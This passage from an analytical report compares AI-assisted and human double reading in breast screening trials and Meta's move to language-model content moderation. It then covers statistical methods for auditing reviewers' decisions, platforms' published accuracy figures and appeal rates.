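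The most likely reason is that the new order had little to correct, since readers found about as many cancers late in a batch as early in it. Any misses the two readers shared probably came from the images or the readers' training. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that readers are good at spotting different abnormalities, so pairing people with different strengths might achieve more than changing the order, though the trial did not test this.

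### Software as one of the readers

Software learns to read mammograms differently from a radiologist, so it might make different mistakes. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial by Dembrower and colleagues, tested it as a replacement for one of the two radiologists. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that the trial included 58,344 women, and that one radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250.

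In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the AI's score for an examination passed a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This kept the human and machine judgements separate until the meeting and let the researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone, but that arrangement saves no reading time.

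The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), also in Sweden, instead showed the AI's output to the radiologists. After each examination, a computer randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program, Transpara, scored the images from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

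The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images before looking at the software's marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The second reader could see the first one's decision, as is normal in that region, and either reader could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. At least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms, and the software could not recall or clear a woman on its own.

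The plan depended on most cancers having high scores. In earlier studies with the same version of the software, between 87% and 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women, a second reader would see about 4.4 of those cancers by reading only the 100 highest-scoring women's exams. Reading the other 900 would add only about 0.6. Second reading by score might save less effort in a flagged queue, because software that has already removed the low-scoring cases may not rank the remaining ones as sharply.

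Researchers assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, gives the final results. The table combines these results with the detection rates that Sánchez quotes from an earlier analysis of the same women.

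| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. For the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, including those at consensus meetings. That is about 1.16 readings per woman instead of 2.08. In the same period, radiologists recalled 617 women without cancer in the AI group and 614 in the control group, so the extra cancers did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

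### The 20% margin

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an amount fixed in advance. Its main measure was interval cancers, and the researchers set the limit at 20% more of these with AI, partly because AI would save so much reading. That limit is a judgement about how many later diagnoses a programme should tolerate to save radiologists' time, and another programme could reasonably have set a stricter one.

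The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported reading passed because the trial's limit was 20% more. It would have failed with a limit of 15%. At the worst end of the range, AI would lead to about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened.

Passing the test does not mean that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference, 82 in the AI group against 93 in the comparison group, could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues reported these figures without testing the differences statistically.

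The rise in sensitivity, by contrast, was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. If the AI group's interval cancer rate had matched the control group's, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

Cancers found at screening rose by 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones must be tumours that would otherwise have been found later or never. All of these detections count as successes when sensitivity is calculated, although earlier treatment may benefit women whose tumours would have been found later and is unnecessary for those whose tumours would never have been found.

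The type of cancer found gives some indication of which explanation matters more. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread from where they started, and some such cancers never would. In the full trial, most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real benefit, but small invasive tumours can also be harmless. Sánchez notes that neither overdiagnosis nor breast cancer deaths were an endpoint of the trial. The women's next screening would be informative, because fewer cancers should turn up then if AI had found them early.

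MASAI offers some reassurance about automation bias. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, readers overlooked far more cancers when the AI had missed them too. A radiologist who reads a low-scoring case alone in MASAI faces the same temptation to trust the software, with no second reader to notice a mistake. If this had led to many more missed cancers, they should have shown up as interval cancers, and the trial's results put any such rise at no more than about 18%.

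The trial tested the score, the marks, the single reading and the instruction about the top 1% together, so it can't show how much each contributed. All the reading took place at one unit in Malmö, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Only those with more than two years could read alone. A programme with less experienced staff might get worse results from removing the second reader.

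Results from routine practice point in the same direction. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, compared with 7.0 before, and recalled fewer women. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison assigned women at random, so differences in the women, staff or equipment could explain some of the gap.

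*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, and estimates that AI raises detection by 13%, with a margin of error from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The paper advises against using this figure because the three studies tested different things. The Korean study, for example, added AI to a programme with only one reader, so the software replaced nobody.

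### A second opinion without arbitration

The Pakistani parliamentary speech also had two readers, but only because two of its 45 flags happened to reach a reviewer. The readers disagreed, and specialists later decided the case. In breast screening, the disagreement alone would have sent the case to arbitration. At Meta, according to the Oversight Board, the case got the extra review because the news outlet was in the cross-check programme.

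When any reviewer can remove a post and no one arbitrates disagreements, repeated review makes a harmless post more likely to be removed. If each review had a 10% chance of wrongly removing the post, and the errors were independent, two reviews would remove it 19% of the time and forty-five would remove it 99% of the time. Independent errors do help find true cases when any reader can flag one, because a second reader may catch a case the first missed.

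The 45 flags were also much weaker evidence than 45 people's opinions would have been. The post stayed the same, so software that misread the speech once would probably misread it again. The caption and the text over the video repeated the line about hanging officials, which may have kept triggering the software. A reviewer who saw only the number of flags might have taken it as strong evidence of a violation.

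### Meta replaces its reviewers

Meta now uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do much of this reviewing. In May 2025 it wrote that these models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026 it announced a wider change and said it would rely less on outside contractors. Companies such as Accenture had supplied many of its moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026).

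By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests at Meta that would have gone to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise this share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. The newspaper's sources say the change would save billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says the models are better.

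Meta reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and uses a model only when tests consistently show it doing better than current methods. People still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the most consequential decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. Without a model, a post in a language with few moderators may get no review.

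Meta's early results include a system that caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. On average, Meta's models found only 10% more violations than people and made 13% fewer errors, according to heise online, so the examples in the March announcement were evidently among the better ones.

Even with these averages, the models could have removed more harmless posts than people did. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and that human reviewers catch 240 of them and wrongly remove 60 harmless posts. They also miss 60 violations, so they make 120 errors in total. A model that finds 10% more violations catches 264 and misses 36. If it makes 13% fewer errors overall, it makes about 104, of which about 68 are wrongful removals. If "errors" means only wrongful removals, the model catches more violations and removes fewer harmless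 posts, but neither heise online nor The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives Meta's definition.

Some of Meta's staff told the Financial Times that the models were still blocking harmless posts or hiding them from other users, that the company was moving too fast and that it lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism. Anonymous complaints can't show how often the models are wrong, and people whose jobs are at risk have a reason to object. But Meta could answer them by publishing error rates for each policy and language.

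The Oversight Board's co-chairs asked for something similar in March. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and of sparing moderators the worst material, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results and regularly audit how the models perform in use.

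Shared errors are a concern here too, because Meta trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions and may have passed on their mistakes. If a model had learned to misread figurative threats in Urdu, comparing it with the most experienced reviewers would reveal this only if those reviewers read the threats correctly and the test included enough such posts. The accuracy figure Meta gets from these comparisons depends on how it samples posts and who decides the right answer.

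### What each replacement had to beat

| | ScreenTrustCAD | MASAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software replaced | One of two radiologists | The second radiologist for about 90% of women | The human reviewer for about half of review requests |
| What researchers or the company compared it with | Two radiologists reading the same women | Double reading of other women, assigned at random | Experienced reviewers and existing methods, in internal tests |
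| How they judged the results | Cancers found at screening | Cancers found at screening, and interval cancers over two years | Accuracy in Meta's own tests |
| People who still see each case | At least one | At least one | None, where a model takes over the review |

MASAI had the most demanding test, even though its software replaced the least human work. The researchers had also set a minimum for the first 80,000 women. They would have had reason to stop if AI-supported reading had found three or fewer cancers per 1,000, but it found 6.1. The results on interval cancers did not come until January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined.

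Meta can't wait two years to learn whether a post was harmful, and for much speech no later event would settle the question. But it could randomly assign posts to a model or a person, then have specialists judge a sample from both groups without knowing which made each decision. Meta has published no such comparison.

Meta also changed models during the rollout. According to The Decoder, staff had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and were then told to switch to Meta's own Muse Spark. Meta says every model must meet accuracy benchmarks before it makes real decisions, so the company presumably tested Muse Spark. But the public figures of 13% fewer errors and 10% more violations were published without the model's name, and a result for Gemini would not show how well Muse Spark moderates.

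## Checking the reviewers: how to sample decisions

To find out how often a system is wrong, someone has to judge a sample of its decisions again. Meta does this when it compares its models with its best reviewers. The error rate applies only to the kind of decision in the sample, so a platform that rechecks only its removals doesn't learn how often it was wrong to leave a post up.

### Four piles of decisions

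Cases in a review system fall into four groups: flagged cases that reviewers confirm, those they dismiss, those that never reach a reviewer because of a cap or a backlog, and cases the software doesn't flag.

In the worked example, ten reviewers who take flags in order of arrival review 7,200 of the 24,400 flags each month. The table assumes they confirm 80% of the true cases they see and 10% of the harmless ones.

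| Pile | Cases a month | Errors in the pile | Share in error | Random sample that would contain about 30 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and confirmed | 1,650 | 590 harmless cases that the team acted on | 36% | 84 |
| Flagged and dismissed | 5,550 | 270 true cases that a reviewer cleared | 5% | 630 |
| Flagged but not reviewed | 17,200 | 3,170 true cases that nobody looked at | 18% | 160 |
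| Never flagged | 975,600 | 500 true cases that the software missed | 0.05% | 58,500 |

The confirmed pile is the easiest to audit, but it leaves out the 3,940 of 5,000 true cases that the team misses. A manager who checked only that pile would learn that 64% of the team's actions were correct and might conclude that wrongful actions were the main problem. In four-fifths of the missed cases, nobody read the flag. Retraining the reviewers would not help catch those cases, and appeals would reveal few of them.

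### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor re-examines 300 randomly chosen dismissals and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, if *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

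The rule gives an upper limit, which can be too high to be useful when errors are rare. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would contain 0.5 misses on average, and about 60% of such samples would contain none. An auditor who found none could say only that the miss rate is below 0.3%, or about 2,900 of the 975,600 unflagged cases. With that many misses, the software's sensitivity would be 61%, and the audit could not distinguish this from the actual 90%.

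An auditor would need to read about 58,500 unflagged cases to find 30 misses. At ten minutes each, that would take 9,750 hours, more than twice as long as reviewing every flag. The estimate would still have a margin of error of about 36%, so it could easily be 350 misses or 650. Narrowing the margin to 20% would mean reading about 187,000 cases.

### Sampling near the threshold

An auditor can use the software's scores to find misses more efficiently, since most misses should score just below the threshold. The table divides the unflagged cases into three score bands and assumes how many of the 500 misses fall in each. The auditor reads 4,000 cases, half of them from the top band.

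| Score | Unflagged cases | Misses | Cases in the sample | Misses likely to turn up | Cases that each sampled case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Middle | 155,600 | 150 | 1,000 | 1 | 156 |
| Lowest | 800,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |

The auditor finds 31 misses in the 4,000 sampled cases. Because the auditor sampled more heavily at the top, each miss is multiplied by the number of cases it represents, which gives an estimated total of 30 × 10 + 1 × 156 = 456, close to the true 500. Treating the sample as random would give about 7,600.

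The sample is weakest in the lowest band. The 1,000 cases drawn from it would contain no misses about 94% of the time, and by the rule of three, finding none would be compatible with up to 2,400 misses in the band. Finding one would add 800 to the estimate. These low-scoring misses may also be the most worrying, because the software gave no sign that they were suspicious. A new slang term for a drug, for example, could put thousands of posts in this band.

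This sample estimates the total about as precisely as 7,400 randomly chosen cases would, less than twice its actual size. Shifting it towards the lower bands, with about 700 cases from the top, 1,400 from the middle and 1,900 from the bottom, would raise that figure to about 10,500. The best sample therefore depends on the question. To find out whether the threshold is too high, an auditor should read cases just below it, as U.S. Bank did before it stopped its tests. To estimate how much the software misses altogether, an auditor has to spend much of the effort on cases that look harmless.

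Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this kind of sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Because the miss rate in each band isn't known beforehand, they first labelled a few comments from every band and used the results to allocate the rest of the sample. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, but the worst needed no fewer. A poor scoring model made the estimate less precise but did not bias it, because people decided what counted as a miss and comments from every band could be selected.

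Carcillo and colleagues cite a related result on models that learn from a stream of data and select which cases people label. Labelling the cases with the most uncertain predictions helps a model adapt to changes near its decision boundary, but labelling random cases works better for changes far from it.

### Rescreening 10% of negative slides

The US federal rule *§ 493.1274 Standard* requires cervical screening laboratories to have a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners pass as negative before reporting the results. The 10% minimum applies to each cytotechnologist's cases separately, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Cytopathology Standards* (2016).

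If a laboratory passes 10,000 slides as negative and 50 of them show disease, the 1,000 slides in the rescreen will include about five of the 50. Even if the rescreener catches all five, about 45 women will receive a false all-clear. The rescreen is therefore more useful for measuring a laboratory's quality than for correcting its mistakes.

It is also a rough measure. By chance, the sample could easily contain two missed slides, or nine, and the laboratory would then estimate 20 misses or 90. Individual screeners are just as hard to compare. At the legal maximum of 100 slides a day, 10,000 slides take at least 100 working days, so the figures above could describe one screener over about five months. A colleague who missed twice as many would average about ten misses in the sample, but would have seven or fewer about 22% of the time, while the better screener would have eight or more about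 13% of the time.

The rule also requires the sample to include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. This should catch more missed disease, but a laboratory then has to reweight the results before using them to estimate its overall miss rate.

When a patient has a serious abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must also review any negative slides it holds from her previous five years. This finds misses efficiently because it starts with women now known to have a serious abnormality or cancer. One laboratory told New York State that the review did nothing to protect patients and taught staff little. It added that the requirement dated from a time of annual screening, and that women now go three or five years between tests. The state replied that federal law required it to keep the rule.

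### Blind re-review

Someone who rereads a cervical screening slide knowing that the woman now has cancer has a reason to look harder than the original screener did. European guidelines therefore recommend mixing the missed slides with randomly selected ones before anyone rereads them, according to *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* (Macios and Nowakowski, 2022).

Estimates of how often the original screener was at fault vary widely. In a pooled analysis that Macios and Nowakowski cite, reviewers reclassified 340 of 655 negative slides (52%) as abnormal. Several other studies found similar rates, but some found only 5% to 15%. Audit methods differ between countries, and how much the reviewers knew may explain part of the gap.

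An auditor who rechecks flagged cases may defer to the first reviewer, as a second reader in medical screening may defer to the first. An audit is blind only if it hides the first reviewer's decisions and mixes confirmed and dismissed cases, because an auditor who receives only dismissed cases can tell how each was decided. Adding unflagged cases would also hide whether the software had flagged a case.

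### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors make mistakes too, and experts often disagree about the same case. Macios and Nowakowski report a US study of nearly 5,000 cervical slides in which agreement between readings, measured by kappa, was 0.46. Kappa is 0 when two readers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If two readers each call 10% of slides abnormal, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. At a kappa of 0.46, they would agree on 90%, but each would call normal about half of the slides that the other calls abnormal.

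A disagreement between auditor and reviewer therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer was wrong. A third person can settle it, as an arbitrator does in breast screening, but this takes more expert time.

Auditors' false alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose an auditor reads 58,500 unflagged cases, 30 of which are misses. The auditor recognises 27 of the misses but also wrongly calls 0.1% of the harmless cases violations, which adds 58 false misses. The auditor therefore reports 85 misses instead of 30, and the estimated total number of misses rises from 500 to about 1,400.

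Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use a standard correction for this at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. If *m* is the measured rate, *r* the auditor's sensitivity and *f* the auditor's false alarm rate, then

true rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With the figures above, the formula brings the estimate back to about 500. But if the team put the auditor's false alarm rate at 0.08% instead of 0.1%, the estimate would be about 700, and measuring such a small rate precisely would take tens of thousands of cases. Having a more experienced person check the 85 apparent misses usually takes less work. This removes most of the false ones, but it can't recover the three misses that the auditor overlooked.

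### Seeded cases

Finding true cases takes up most of an auditor's time. A manager can test reviewers without that search by planting, or "seeding", known cases in the queue. Airport X-ray systems do this by inserting the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and recording whether the screener stops the bag.

About 60 seeded true cases are enough to estimate a reviewer's sensitivity to within ten percentage points if it is around 80%. In the worked example, each reviewer sees 720 cases a month, so adding 20 seeded cases a month for three months would increase the workload by less than 3%. The system must not delete a real post or block a real payment when a reviewer confirms a seeded case.

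The result depends on where the seeded cases come from. Known true cases are usually ones that somebody caught, and these tend to be easier. In a study that Macios and Nowakowski describe, 34 of 43 missed smears (79%) contained fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of 45 smears (11%) that screeners had caught. Testing screeners only on caught smears would make them look better than they are, while seeding only missed smears, as the European guidelines suggest for audits, would make them look worse.

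Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because reviewers say yes more readily when true cases are common. Putting all 60 cases into one month's queue would raise the share of true cases from 18% to 25%. Evans and colleagues avoided this in their hospital study by spreading the cases over nine months. Seeded cases test only the reviewers, not whether the software failed to flag true cases.

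### Scoring individual moderators

Managers also use audit samples to score individuals, and small samples can make those scores unfair. Facebook was checking a sample of its reviewers' decisions every week in 2018. Suppose a company rechecks 50 of each moderator's decisions a week and expects 95% of them to be right. A moderator who is right 95% of the time will fall short in 46% of weeks, and one who is right only 90% of the time will pass in 11% of weeks. Pooling twelve weeks of checks would narrow the margin of error to about two percentage points.

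The mix of cases in the sample also matters. If 18% of flags are true, a random sample of 50 decisions will include about nine true cases, and a moderator who dismissed every flag would be right about 82% of the time. A manager can avoid rewarding this by sampling confirmed and dismissed cases separately and reporting the two kinds of error separately.

Scores also depend on how difficult each reviewer's cases are. The federal rule requires US cytology laboratories to compare each screener's results with the laboratory's overall figures and record the reasons for any difference. This at least gives screeners with harder slides a chance to have that difficulty taken into account.

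EU rules require platforms to report error rates for their moderation software. Reporting the accuracy of human reviewers is optional under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets out how platforms must report on moderation.

### The accuracy figures that platforms publish

The same regulation requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity) for automated moderation. The first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the overall figures from eight platforms.

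| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is the least informative column, for the reason given in the worked example. Wei and colleagues built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten words. It was nearly 95% accurate, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were harmless.

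TikTok's precision of 97.6% means that about one automated removal in 42 was a mistake. According to Social Media Today, software alone removed about 98 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026. If its precision was the same as in late 2025, about 2.3 million of those removals were wrong.

But the figure doesn't account for misses, because the calculation uses only removed videos. A platform that removes 1,000 videos, 976 of them correctly, has a precision of 97.6% whether it misses 100 violations or 100,000. Its recall would be 91% in the first case and 1% in the second.

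TikTok reports a recall of 93.8%, but this does not seem to be the share of all violating videos that its software catches. For every 1,000 correct removals, a precision of 97.6% implies about 25 wrongful removals and a recall of 93.8% implies about 66 missed violations, or 91 errors in total. TikTok also reports an accuracy of 91.8%, which means that 8.2% of decisions are errors. If all three figures describe the same set of videos, the 91 errors come from about 1,106 videos, of which 1,066 (96%) broke the rules. Yet TikTok removes only about 0.5% of all uploads, so it seems to have tested the software mostly on videos that a person or a system had already found suspicious.

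Snapchat's figures can't all come from the same set of cases. Its precision and recall imply 117 errors for every 1,000 correct removals, which would make its accuracy at least about 90%, but Snapchat reports 84%. It may have averaged results from different classifiers. YouTube's recall implies that its software caught about one violation in 670, which is hard to believe for the whole system.

The regulation may have contributed to this, because its instructions call for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Nobody can calculate recall without also sampling content that stayed up. Facebook's 52% may reflect a harder test rather than worse software, so ranking the platforms by recall could put the one with the easiest test first.

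Changes over time are also hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and its accuracy for the second half was 91.8% under the new template. The drop more likely reflects a new definition of accuracy than a sudden fall in performance.

Averages also hide differences between languages. The regulation requires the largest platforms to report separate figures for each official EU language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

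Meta also publishes its worldwide precision, the share of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put both at a little over 90% by mid-2026. Meta prefers to cite the share of all content that it wrongly removed, which was less than 0.1%. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, that limit would still allow hundreds of millions of mistakes.

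A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta calls a very brief period.

### Estimating what users see

Platforms can measure the harm that gets past both software and reviewers by sampling views instead of decisions. Prevalence is the share of views that went to violating content, so a post with a million views counts as much as a million posts with one view each. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimated that 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views were of violent and graphic content that broke its rules, about one view in 500.

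Prevalence cannot replace recall, because it can fall when moderators catch more violations, when fewer people post them or when the platform's ranking shows them to fewer users. But unlike precision, it rises when moderators miss violations and users see them. The EU regulation now requires platforms to report some measure of users' exposure to violating content.

Rare violations cause the same difficulty here as in an audit of unflagged cases. Some kinds make up between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 items, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020). On many days, even a carefully chosen sample at Facebook contained none, so Torabi and colleagues reported an upper limit on their frequency, much as an auditor would with the rule of three.

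Pinterest takes a new sample every day. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, so popular and suspicious items are selected more often. Dobi and colleagues correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. At the same sample size, this sampling method found between 6 and 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each type of violation, Pinterest can detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%.

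Favoring high-risk decisions more strongly in the sample helps only up to a point. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, and using the square of the score narrowed it by another 15%. Using the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. This happens because, as in the lowest band of the worked example, a violation with a low score rarely enters the sample but carries a very large weight when it does.

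A large language model now labels Pinterest's samples, at about 5% of the cost of human labelling. On test items that specialists had already judged, its accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. Dobi and colleagues tune it mainly to avoid false alarms, because a false alarm rate of 0.1% would roughly double the measured prevalence if the true prevalence were 0.1%. People also recheck a random part of each day's sample.

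A change in the people or model labelling the sample can look like a change in what users see. Meta's estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which it attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In March 2026 Meta said it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Its next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

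The fall may be real, but Meta changed both its enforcement and its way of measuring in the same period. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, they may overlook the same violations, which would then be missing from the prevalence figure too. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. Meta could show how much of the fall is real by having people label part of the same sample without seeing the AI's answers.

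## Correcting wrong decisions and deciding who answers for them

Some mistakes come to light because the person affected falls ill, rings the bank or complains to the platform. Organisations hear almost nothing about other kinds of error unless auditors look for them.

| Mistake | Who can notice it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wrongly blocked | The customer | Usually at once |
| Card fraud missed | The cardholder | Days or weeks |
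| Post wrongly removed | The person who posted it | When the notice arrives |
| Harmful post left up | Users who see it | Perhaps never |
| Cancer missed | The patient, or the next screening | Up to about three years |
| Harmless tumour treated | Nobody | Never |
| Innocent customer reported to the Treasury | Almost nobody | Usually never |
| Money laundering missed | Investigators working on another case | Years, or never |

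### How mistakes come back

A customer whose card is wrongly declined will probably call the bank that day, but missed frauds take longer to surface. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay with data from a large payments company. Investigators confirmed fewer than 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and fewer than 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to ten days, and cardholders reported some frauds weeks later. If a manager raised the alert threshold and counted the missed frauds a day later, fewer than a third of the compromised cards would be known, and the change would look safer than it was.

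Banks can learn something from later payments while they wait. More than 90% of the compromised cards had another transaction within a day of the first fraud. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to score each payment using both earlier and later payments, and it performed better than a similar model that used only earlier ones. For example, a strange payment abroad looks less suspicious if all the later ones come from the same country, because the cardholder is probably travelling. A bank could therefore reopen a case when new evidence arrives, without waiting for a complaint.

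Breast screening programmes learn about false alarms within weeks, from further tests, and about missed cancers over two or three years. They never learn which tumours did not need treatment, so if a mammogram reader recalled more and more women with harmless tumours, the programme would count each of those recalls as a correct detection.

Suspicious activity reports produce the least feedback. A bank that files one rarely hears whether investigators found it useful, and it may not tell the customer, who therefore can't correct a mistake. If the police later request the account's records, that suggests the suspicion was worth reporting, but silence could mean that the customer was innocent or that nobody had time to look. Regulators fine banks for failing to file reports and seldom for filing too many, so an analyst in doubt has a reason to file.

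### Why few people appeal

Most people who could appeal a decision do not. US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have revealed fewer than 100,000 mistakes.

If people appeal a share *a* of decisions, a share *r* of those appeals succeed, and the appeal body is always right, the error rate across all decisions lies between *ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*). It is at the lower limit if every decision that nobody appealed was correct, and at the upper limit if every one of them was wrong. Customers in the insurer Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a congressional letter reported in 2023 by ProPublica, a non-profit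 news organisation. If those appeals were all decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anything from 16% to 96%.

The true figure is probably well below 96%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But to appeal, people also need time, confidence and some idea of why the decision went against them, and none of these depends on whether the decision was right.

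### The 59% at Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies that hear EU users' complaints about platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of which fell within its remit. It made just over 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. Its staff saw the disputed content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%) of them. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content within 30 days, so the centre decided in the user's favour by default.

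The 59% does not estimate how often platforms get decisions wrong, because users and organisations chose which disputes to bring. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the 2,907 cases, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of those. Another organisation submitted hundreds of racist comments posted around a single football match in March 2026. The centre had reviewed 20 of these and overturned the platform's decision on all of them. Someone who searches for rule-breaking posts that a platform has left up will find many, even if the platform removes most such posts.

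The platforms also influenced which cases the centre could examine. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The platforms sometimes said they could not find the content. The centre would have overturned 17% of the disputed decisions on their merits if all the missing cases had been decided for the platforms, and 88% if they had all been decided for the users.

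The overall overturn rate also depends on the mix of disputes. The centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up, 52% of decisions to remove one and 35% of account suspensions. Complaints about posts left up made up nearly three-quarters of the cases with content but only 39% of those within the centre's remit. If the centre had reviewed the three types in the proportions in which users submitted them, and overturned each type at the same rate, it would have overturned about 49% overall.

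Some of the remaining disagreement may come from unclear rules. The centre's reviewers apply each platform's own policies, and they overturned 70% of decisions to leave up alleged hate speech but only 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation. Platforms might handle misinformation better, or their misinformation policies might make it easier to defend either decision.

The centre's figures are more useful for deciding where to audit. A Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed disputes, most of them about posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platform had never assessed. A platform could check whether its Slovak moderation is weak by auditing a random sample of Slovak posts.

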